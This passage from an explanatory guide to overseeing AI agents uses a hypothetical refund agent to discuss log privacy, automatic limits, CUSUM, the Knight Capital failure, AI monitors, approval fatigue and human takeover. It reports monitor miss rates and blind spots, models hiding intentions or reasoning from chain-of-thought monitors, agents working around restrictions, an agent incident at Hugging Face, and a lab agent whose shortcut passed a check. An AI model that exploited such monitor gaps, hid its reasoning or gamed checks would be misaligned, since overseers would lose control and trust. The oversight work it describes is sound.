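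### The privacy of those in the record

Recording full text also exposes the people who appear in it. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring coding agents, reports 1,326 records containing secrets in real session data. Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use what is in it, so a log meant to make an agent safer can become a target. The system in *Soei* applies its privacy rules as data enters the log, before anyone can read it.

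Removing personal details also makes a log harder to check. If the shop deletes every account number, staff can no longer confirm that refunds went to the right accounts. The software could instead replace each account's number with a unique code that stays the same throughout the log. Staff could then see that forty refunds went to one account without seeing whose it was, and a manager could look up the number if there was good reason to. *AI Trust OS* suggests that each record also show whether software has removed personal data from it.

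Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over many of a person's activities, logs of the agents will also record what that person does. They propose controlling both how many records a reader can see and how much detail those records show. A manager might see only weekly totals, an engineer might see traces without names, and an investigator might have to justify a request for one identified customer's file. They also note that an operator can monitor an agent in real time without storing anything, much as a messaging service can filter out a harmful message without keeping the conversation. This protects customers' privacy well, but it leaves no evidence if the monitoring misses something.

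The record also includes information about employees. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Chappidi and colleagues (2025) showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work and raise fears of surveillance. Only 9 of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo studied dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance.

Tamper-evident logs make personal data harder to delete. If the shop erases a customer's details from entry 4, every later check of the chain will fail. The shop can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only their hash in the chain. Hashing the details together with a secret random number prevents anyone from guessing them by trying likely names. The shop can later delete the file and the random number without breaking the chain.

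### When a record leads to action

Even a complete trace may not help a person the agent harmed. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of checking moves to the software that sets permissions, keeps records and allows interruptions. If that software only keeps records, users have to find and prove errors themselves, often after it is too late to change anything. On this view, a trace provides accountability only when it connects an action to someone who can question the action and require a correction.

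An agent might wrongly refuse a customer a refund because it relied on an outdated policy. The shop may have a complete trace of the refusal, including that policy, and could correct the error in a minute if someone looked at it. But the customer does not know the trace exists, has no reference number for it, and receives automatic replies.

To see how common this imbalance is, Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these 63 documents, 40 clearly described how the agent used tools and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only 6 made clear where a check took place before a consequential action, 4 described a checker independent of the agent, 2 described how to repair a wrong action, and 1 explained how an affected person could challenge it. Many more mentioned these things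 vaguely. For instance, 38 partly described repair.

Shi and DiFranzo's argument is stronger than their counts. One person did the main coding, no second coder tested its reliability, and a research paper on tool use has little reason to discuss complaints procedures. The 17 other sources showed the same pattern, since 9 had clear traces and none had clear repair procedures, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo also acknowledge that companies may have procedures they do not publish. Their audit therefore cannot show that better records have displaced better remedies in practice.

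The distinction is still valid without the counts, at least for outsiders. It matters less for the operator, which already has the authority to act. The shop can use its trace to recover wrong refunds and correct the policy without anyone's permission. Its problem is more often timing. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that observability tools collect data for later inspection, so a record can help stop a fault only if an automatic limit, a monitor or a person reads it while the fault is still happening.

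Somebody also has to be responsible for responding. In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for monitoring its AI. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Both teams have accurate records, but each may assume the other is dealing with the problem.

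The shop can fix most of this cheaply. It can put a reference number in every refund email, name an employee with authority to reverse the agent's decision, and let that employee open the matching trace. It should keep the trace for at least as long as a customer can dispute the decision, and suspend automatic deletion once a dispute begins.

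## Setting automatic limits that halt an agent

The shop knows from its records that the refund agent normally pays out $300 a minute. To set a limit based on that figure, the shop has to choose what to measure and over what period, what the software does when the agent reaches the limit, and who may raise it.

### What to measure

The measured quantity should be as close to the harm as possible. For the refund agent that is the money it pays out, while for the server agent the number of records changed matters more than its spending. Every quantity misses some kinds of harm, so most agents need limits on more than one.

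| Quantity | Fault it can reveal | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money moved | Too many refunds, or refunds that are too large | Refunds to the wrong people at the normal rate |
| Records changed | A command that alters a whole table instead of one row | One wrong change to a vital record |
| Actions per minute | An agent stuck in a loop | A single destructive command |
| Errors from other systems | Repeated attempts at something other software refuses | Harmful actions that succeed |
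| Computing cost | A run that continues without progress | Harm that costs almost nothing to do |
| New outside addresses contacted | Data going to an unfamiliar recipient | Data going to a familiar recipient who should not have it |

The software that keeps the refund total should run outside the agent, so that a fault in the agent does not corrupt the count. The shop also needs a rule for when the counter fails. TechTarget advises switching an agent to a locked or restricted mode if the software that controls it loses its network connection. The shop could also halt the agent if the refund total has not changed for five minutes, since about thirty refunds normally go out in that time.

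### The form of the limit

A per-action limit, such as $200 for any one refund, is the simplest, because software can check it without knowing about earlier refunds. A per-period limit caps the total for a minute or an hour, so it catches a run of small errors. A cumulative limit never resets by itself. The shop might let the agent pay out $500,000, a little more than a normal day's refunds, and then require a manager to check the records before renewing the allowance. This would halt the agent even if a fault left its rate of refunds unchanged, though only after a large loss.

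Another kind of limit compares the agent's current activity with its past activity, for instance by halting it when refunds reach three times the usual level for that hour of the week. This limit adapts to busy and quiet times. But if the software keeps recalculating the usual level from recent data, a slowly growing fault becomes part of that level.

The length of the period also matters. The rule from the earlier example, $1,000 in any 60 seconds, triggers quickly but never catches a fault that doubles refunds to $600 a minute. The shop can add a second limit of $5,000 in ten minutes, which would catch that fault because the agent would pay out $6,000 in that time.

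### What happens at the limit

The software can refuse the next action, slow the agent down, pause one task or halt the agent. TechTarget recommends mild responses to mild faults, such as slowing an agent that has overspent on computing. Stockbrokers distinguish hard blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from soft blocks, which hold an order until a member of staff releases it. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, recommends in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that firms write down the steps for deciding on a release, record the reason for each release, and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. A soft block would suit the shop on the day after a holiday, when a high total probably means genuine returns.

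It also matters whether the software checks before or after the action. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Such a check can fail because of a small mistake in the sequence of steps. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes a firm whose system blocked a customer only after letting it enter one more order, which breached the threshold.

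If a shop's payment software adds each proposed refund to the total and refuses any that would take it past $5,000, the agent cannot exceed the limit. A rule that sends a stop command based on completed refunds can overshoot, because it acts only after the money has been paid. The advance check is better wherever all payments pass through one program that the operator controls. Where they don't, such as when the agent works inside another company's service, the operator may have only the stop command.

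### Who may raise the limit

Somebody will want a higher limit on a busy day, so it matters who controls it. The market access rule requires brokers to keep financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control", and FINRA criticises brokers that let a trading venue set their thresholds or that use a supplier's tools without understanding them. By the same reasoning, the shop should set its own cap rather than accept the default in the agent software, and the agent should have no permission to change that cap.

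FINRA also found that some firms changed limits during the day without approval or a written reason, and that some did not make sure temporary increases were reversed. It recommends testing any software meant to restore the old limit. A manager at the shop might raise the cap to $8,000 for the Monday after a holiday and set the increase to expire automatically at midnight.

### How much the shop loses before the halt

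When a limit works by stop command, the operator can estimate the loss in advance:

loss before halt = loss per second × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + value of actions already under way

Detection ends when the measured quantity reaches the limit. Decision time is zero for an automatic limit but may be minutes if a person has to agree. Execution time runs from the halt command until the agent can no longer act. It also covers actions the agent has already handed to another system, which will complete them despite the command.

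Suppose the shop caps refunds at $5,000 per fixed 10-minute block, and the fault begins at the start of a block. The agent pays out $50 a second, so it reaches the cap after 100 seconds. If stopping it takes another 30 seconds, the loss is $50 × 130 = $6,500. If the payment company is also holding 20 refunds that the shop can't recall, the loss rises to $7,500. A two-minute wait for a supervisor's approval would add $6,000, as before.

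A fixed block is weak near its end because the counter then resets to zero. If the fault begins 44 seconds before the reset, the total for the old block stops just short of $5,000, and the agent gets a new allowance. It pays out $7,200 in wrong refunds before the cap triggers and $8,700 before it stops. A rolling limit avoids this by always counting the last ten minutes. When the fault begins, the rolling total already includes $3,000 of normal refunds, so it reaches $5,000 after about 44 seconds, and the shop loses about $3,700. The software has to store the time of every recent refund, which is a small burden.

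The shop could also lower the cap, but then more ordinary activity would trigger it. To see how much more, suppose that customers ask for refunds independently of each other, that every refund is exactly $50, and that the agent restarts at each new block. It averages 60 genuine refunds a block on an ordinary day and 90 on a busy one. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind, then gives these results for the 144 blocks in a day:

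| Cap per fixed block | Loss if the fault starts with the block | False halts, ordinary day | False halts, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $5,500 | About 1 | About 125 |
| $5,000 | $6,500 | Almost none | About 23 |
| $6,000 | $7,500 | Almost none | About 1 in every 5 such days |

Real refunds vary in size and tend to arrive in clusters, so the true number of false halts would be higher. Even so, the table shows that a cap can be harmless for months but unworkable on a busy day. Lowering the cap from $6,000 to $5,000 saves $1,000 per fault but causes 23 interruptions on each busy day. Cutting the stopping time from 30 seconds to 10 saves the same amount without causing any interruptions.

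### Detecting a smaller change

A cap is slow to catch a fault that raises the rate only a little. If the agent issues 9 refunds a minute instead of 6, it pays out an average of $4,500 every ten minutes, and the $5,000 cap triggers only when random variation pushes the total over the limit. On the assumptions above, that takes about an hour on average.

Factories have the same problem with machines that drift out of adjustment, and many use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes it as primarily a way to detect a gradual shift. The method adds up small departures from normal until they amount to something. JMP, a maker of statistics software, describes a one-sided version that starts at zero and signals when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The usual formula is

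S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the number of refunds in minute *t*, minus the normal average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies). The allowance *k* is subtracted every minute, so ordinary fluctuations cancel out, and the sum never falls below zero. SigmaXL, another statistics package, uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 as its default settings. With an average of 6 refunds a minute and a standard deviation of 2.5, a run might look like this, with the fault starting in minute 4:

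| Minute | Refunds | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 11 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

No single minute looks alarming, but the sum passes 5 in minute 9. By then the agent has issued 57 refunds worth $2,850 since the fault began. The cap would typically take an hour to trigger, and in that time the agent would have paid out about $27,000.

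CUSUM involves the same trade-off as the cap. According to SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a threshold (*h*) of 4 detects a small shift sooner than a threshold of 5 but gives more false alarms. For normally distributed readings, a standard approximation puts the average gap between false alarms at about 340 readings for *h* = 4 and 940 for *h* = 5. With one reading a minute, the lower threshold gives a false alarm about every 6 hours instead of every 16, and detects a shift of one standard deviation about two minutes earlier. SigmaXL also notes a recommendation to raise *k* to about 0.9, so that the chart responds only to shifts big enough to matter. Given these false alarm rates, the shop would do better to have CUSUM alert a person or slow the agent, and to leave the automatic halt to the cap.

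### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of a missing limit involves ordinary trading software. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-sending system malfunctioned, costing the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes the sequence of events.

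Knight had installed new code over several days to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function, unused since 2003, that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on.

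The counter was an automatic limit that Knight had accidentally disabled seven years earlier. Without it, the server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that were already complete. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. By then, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, starting at about 8:01 a.m. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace of that morning, the position would have passed the limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could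 block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Detection took very little of the 45 minutes. Staff spent the rest looking for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

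The market access rule had been in force for about a year, and the SEC found that Knight had violated it. The firm did not check orders at the last point before they reached the market, for example by comparing orders leaving the system with orders entering it, and it had no firm-wide threshold that blocked orders automatically. Knight had reviewed its controls, but largely by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data in the live market, Knight fixed that fault but did not investigate further. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

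The SEC judged with hindsight that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Leaving the limit unconnected is harder to excuse, because Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. An operator whose dashboard shows many limits should find out which ones can block an action.

### Market-wide trading halts

US exchanges also halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 index falls too far in a day. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the afternoon, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their advisers from large trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market.

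The report also shows that trading continues while a halt is being carried out. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, but CME, which runs the related futures market, halted trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in that time. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the four halts. Few operators of AI agents will be able to reverse actions in this way.

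Economists disagree about whether the halts help. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after the March 2020 reopenings, but trading volume also rose and buyers returned to the hardest-hit shares. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a "magnet effect", in which volatility climbs steeply as the market nears the threshold and makes a halt more likely, and found support for it in market data. The Working Group saw no sign of this effect in March 2020, and neither did the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, in its research, though both have a stake in the answer. In China, where individual investors dominate, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

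Little of this dispute applies to the shop. A magnet effect requires traders who know the threshold and hurry to act before it is reached, so it is much more relevant to trading agents than to agents that pay refunds.

In 1988 the exchanges set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. They raised it to 350 points in early 1997, but share prices had risen so much that when the market reached the trigger that October, 350 points was only 4.5%. The industry decided this was too low and switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the first threshold to 7%. A dollar limit on an agent goes out of date as the point triggers did. If the shop's business doubles, normal refunds reach $6,000 every ten minutes, and the $5,000 cap halts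 the agent all day even though nothing is wrong.

### Harm that a limit does not cap

Losses can overshoot an agent's limit just as they can overshoot a stop-loss order, but the formula makes the overshoot predictable. The limit does not cover some other losses.

A single action can do harm that a later halt can't undo. An agent capped at 100 e-mails an hour can still send a customer's medical details to a stranger. A cap also misses harm that doesn't raise the total it limits. If a fault makes the agent refuse every refund, the money paid out drops to zero and never reaches the cap, while customers with valid claims go unpaid. The shop can add a lower limit, or a second CUSUM that adds up shortfalls, but only if it anticipates the fault. Monitors that judge an agent's behaviour instead of counting its actions may catch some of the harm that these limits miss.

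Harm can also spread over many agents. Suppose the shop grows and runs ten refund agents, each of which normally refunds $3,000 per block and has its own cap of $5,000. A bad update to the refund policy affects all of them, and each pays out $4,900 per block in wrong refunds. No cap triggers, and the shop loses $49,000 every ten minutes. FINRA criticises brokers that make the same mistake by relying on several stand-alone controls without considering the total, for example when one customer sends excessive messages through several connections at once.

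The remedy is a shared budget, a single limit on the agents' combined total. It can be proportionally much tighter than separate limits because random peaks in one agent's work tend to coincide with lulls in another's. Under the same assumptions, a cap of $3,500 on a single agent would cause about 16 false halts on an ordinary day. A shared cap of $35,000 on ten agents would cause about two a year, and it would catch the bad policy update after seven minutes. The shared cap has no such advantage on busy days, when all ten agents have more work at once.

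A shared budget adds a delay because every agent has to check the same counter before it pays, and if the counter fails, all ten agents stop. One faulty agent can also use up the other nine agents' allowance, so the individual caps should stay in place. The counter must reserve the money before each payment and return it if the payment fails. Otherwise, two agents can both read that $50 remains and both spend it.

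Delaying execution helps with actions that nobody can undo. If the shop holds every refund for ten minutes before sending it to the payment company, the 130 wrong refunds in the $6,500 example are still waiting when the agent stops. The shop then loses nothing, if the halt also freezes the queue. The cap must count refunds when the agent requests them. If it counts them only when they are paid, the hold delays detection by the same ten minutes, and the first $6,500 is gone before the halt. The hold also makes customers wait longer for their money, and staff have to separate the wrong refunds from the 47 or so genuine ones in the queue. Delay is unsuitable for work that has to happen at once, such as restarting a failed server.

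Per-action caps restrict how far losses can exceed the stop-loss limit before the agent halts. With a maximum of $200 per refund and one refund a second, an agent that takes 30 seconds to stop can lose at most another $6,000. Without that maximum, a misplaced decimal point that turned each $50 refund into $5,000 could cost $150,000 in the same 30 seconds. But the cap also means that a customer who returns a $900 oven has to wait for a manager's approval. The server agent's equivalent is a maximum number of records per command, which slows legitimate bulk changes.

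## Alerts, approvals and takeover by people

The shop needs a monitor to catch wrong refunds that stay below the cap. A monitor is software, often an AI model, that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A person then has to decide how to respond.

### How a monitor raises an alert

A monitor typically scores how likely each action, or a whole run, is to be harmful, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Its accuracy depends partly on what it reads. A tool call shows only that the refund agent paid $50 to an account. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought might show that the agent found no sign of a returned kettle but paid anyway to avoid a complaint. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective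 than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's own text, because a persuasive justification might sway the decision. In tests, detection got worse when Anthropic put that text and the tools' results back in. The disadvantage is that the classifier has no information about where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, it may have found that number in a search or made it up. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary, since checking actions can block a harmful act whatever the reasoning behind it, and checking reasoning can reveal the purpose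 of an act that looks innocent.

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the agent is working around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alert turns out to be false.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitor that the company uses for its research. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity with every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or destructive behaviour. If the investigators find a likely violation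 of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

The person who answers an alert needs enough information to make a decision, but no more than they can read in time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act on it. For the refund agent, an alert might show that it paid 60 refunds in the last minute instead of the usual 6, and that 57 of them have no return on record. One button would pause the agent and another would let it continue.

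### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI adopted a time limit for such decisions in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring covers training and evaluation runs in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and all use of its Astra model with tools.

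OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) specifies that the 30 minutes begin with the page. OpenAI has a separate 30-minute target for sending an alert after its monitoring first picks up a concern, so a case could meet both targets and still take an hour.

Half an hour is far too long for the shop. Suppose the refund cap only alerts a supervisor instead of halting the agent. The faulty agent takes 100 seconds to reach the cap, the supervisor takes the full 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, and the halt takes another 30 seconds. By the formula for the loss before a halt, the shop loses

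$50 × (100 + 1,800 + 30) = $96,500

An automatic halt would have limited the loss to $6,500. If the alert also took 30 minutes to reach the supervisor, the loss would be $186,500.

OpenAI did not write its rule for payments, and its staff can pause a run sooner. The shop should first halt or slow the agent, then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart it.

OpenAI intends to depend less on how quickly people respond, and its stated "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is also developing software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of the US Congress the same thing in general terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House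 Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that the process still depends on people.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900).

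The company can have a second, more careful check examine only the flagged runs. If that check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, the day looks like this:

| | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Total alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Both checks | About 85 | About 50 | About 135 | 63% |

If each alert takes a person ten minutes, the first check alone creates about 180 hours of work a day, which would require 23 people on eight-hour shifts. With the second check, three people can handle the alerts. They are also more likely to take an alert seriously if most alerts are real.

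The second check lets through four or five bad runs that the first caught. Its error rates have to come from tests on runs the first check flagged, because those are the hard cases. A second model that resembles the first may make the same mistakes and so remove far fewer false alerts than the table suggests.

Anthropic found a similar trade-off in auto mode. A second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

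How many false positives an operator can accept depends on how disruptive each one is. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a mistaken block leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. A false alert that wakes an engineer at 3 a.m. is much more disruptive than a mistaken block.

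Missed cases are harder to count than false alerts because nobody reviews a run that raised no alert. In the example, about 15 bad runs a day pass both checks, hidden among almost 99,900 unflagged runs. If staff reviewed a random 1,000 of these, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding any bad runs. OpenAI has acknowledged, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in real traffic without more targeted tests. A vendor that quotes a detection rate should therefore be able to say which test cases it used.

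### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its research monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors, though the figure varies widely with the type of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total computing used for monitoring.

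Srikumar and Nguyen cite a two-stage check on Anthropic's traffic, which suggests that such costs can fall. Its classifiers screen conversations for attempts to get a model to give forbidden answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which the first classifier passes about 10% of exchanges to a second one that uses roughly three times as much compute. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the pair uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier can have many false positives because it only sends exchanges for a closer look instead of refusing them.

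That arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the extra computation fell from the 23.7% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports for the first version to Srikumar and Nguyen's figure of about 1%, so other improvements must have contributed. The first stage can use less computation if it relies on an activation probe, a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that used probes as a first stage before a classifier that needs more computation. OpenAI's monitor also begins with detectors of this kind.

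Anthropic's 1% is too low an estimate for agent monitoring, though, because its classifiers judge single exchanges, whereas OpenAI's investigators may have to follow a long run through many tool calls. Monitoring should take far fewer resources for an agent that follows a few fixed steps, like the refund agent, than for one that runs commands for hours.

### When a model's reasoning is hard to read

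A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works only if that text reflects what the model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that the chain of thought does not always accurately describe a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

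GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor in this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to OpenAI's documentation, the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

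According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra's reasoning no longer takes place in natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues complained that the first press report had caused undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of the new design. An operator who relies on written reasoning could still lose much of that protection by switching to a newer model. The shop should repeat its monitoring tests whenever it changes the model, and keep checks that do not depend on the reasoning, such as comparing each refund with the order.

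### Approving actions one at a time

A person who has looked at an alert can often do something milder than stopping the agent. People can also step in before any alert, most commonly by approving certain actions in advance. Approval suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to judge from what is on the screen. A supervisor who sees a $900 refund next to the order and the return slip can decide in a few seconds whether to allow it.

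Approval works less well the more often people have to give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

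The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. They caught 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point over the classifier alone.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers were working on a practice project, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test results, but an AI model graded the harm, and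 users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests wear people out, but notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. But for routine work, the experiment is good evidence against relying on a person clicking "approve" dozens of times a day.

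### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions across Claude Code and Anthropic's API. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one.

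The figures do not show whether users stepped in soon enough or how many problems they missed. The change may reflect trust, but Anthropic notes that some users may have been adjusting the settings to their preferences, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time.

Interrupting also requires someone to keep watching. Over three months, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, but few people can watch a screen attentively for 45 minutes. The agent also stops to request clarification, which helps somewhat. On the hardest tasks, it did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it. However, it does so only when it detects its own uncertainty, so nothing would prompt the refund agent to check an outdated policy that it treated as current.

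### Other ways to intervene

Editing the plan before the work starts lets a person make one decision about many actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to object to. Plan review suits long tasks whose steps the reviewer understands, such as a change to the shop's website. The approval becomes less useful as the agent departs from the plan, which may happen whenever it hits an error. If the server agent planned to archive old orders and later decides to delete them to free up space, nobody has approved the deletion. The software should require a new approval when an action falls outside the plan.

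Slowing the agent suits harm that grows with the number of actions. If the shop's software responds to the alert by cutting the faulty agent from 60 refunds a minute to the usual 6, the shop loses $6,500 before the slowdown takes effect and $5 a second afterwards. It loses another $9,000 during a 30-minute investigation, for a total of $15,500 instead of $96,500. Slowing does not help against a single destructive command. It also makes genuine customers wait behind the wrong refunds, and as the queue grows, staff will be tempted to lift the limit before they have found the fault.

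Staff can remove a single tool when a fault affects only part of the agent's work. Without its payment tool, the refund agent can still look up orders and answer questions while staff pay urgent refunds by hand. This protects the shop less if another tool can do the same job, so if the agent can also issue store credit, the shop may have to remove that tool too. Staff also have to record why they removed a tool, or a colleague may restore it the next day to clear the backlog.

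In a takeover, a person does the agent's work. This suits an unusual case that the agent cannot handle, such as a customer who disputes a refusal. Taking over an entire workload is much harder. If a refund takes an employee two minutes, the shop needs 12 people to keep up with the agent's normal 6 a minute. It probably no longer employs that many, and its remaining staff may be out of practice. They also need to know which refunds the agent has finished and which are still under way, or they will pay some customers twice. A takeover plan needs a current list of unfinished work, regular practice and a decision about which refunds can wait.

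### What oversight looked like in a laboratory

Experts can find it hard to supervise an agent even in their own field. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. It passed because that fly's speed happened to be close to the average, which put the results within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. Someone who approved the work based on the final figures alone would have missed it, and the same shortcut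 could have given a wrong answer with other flies.

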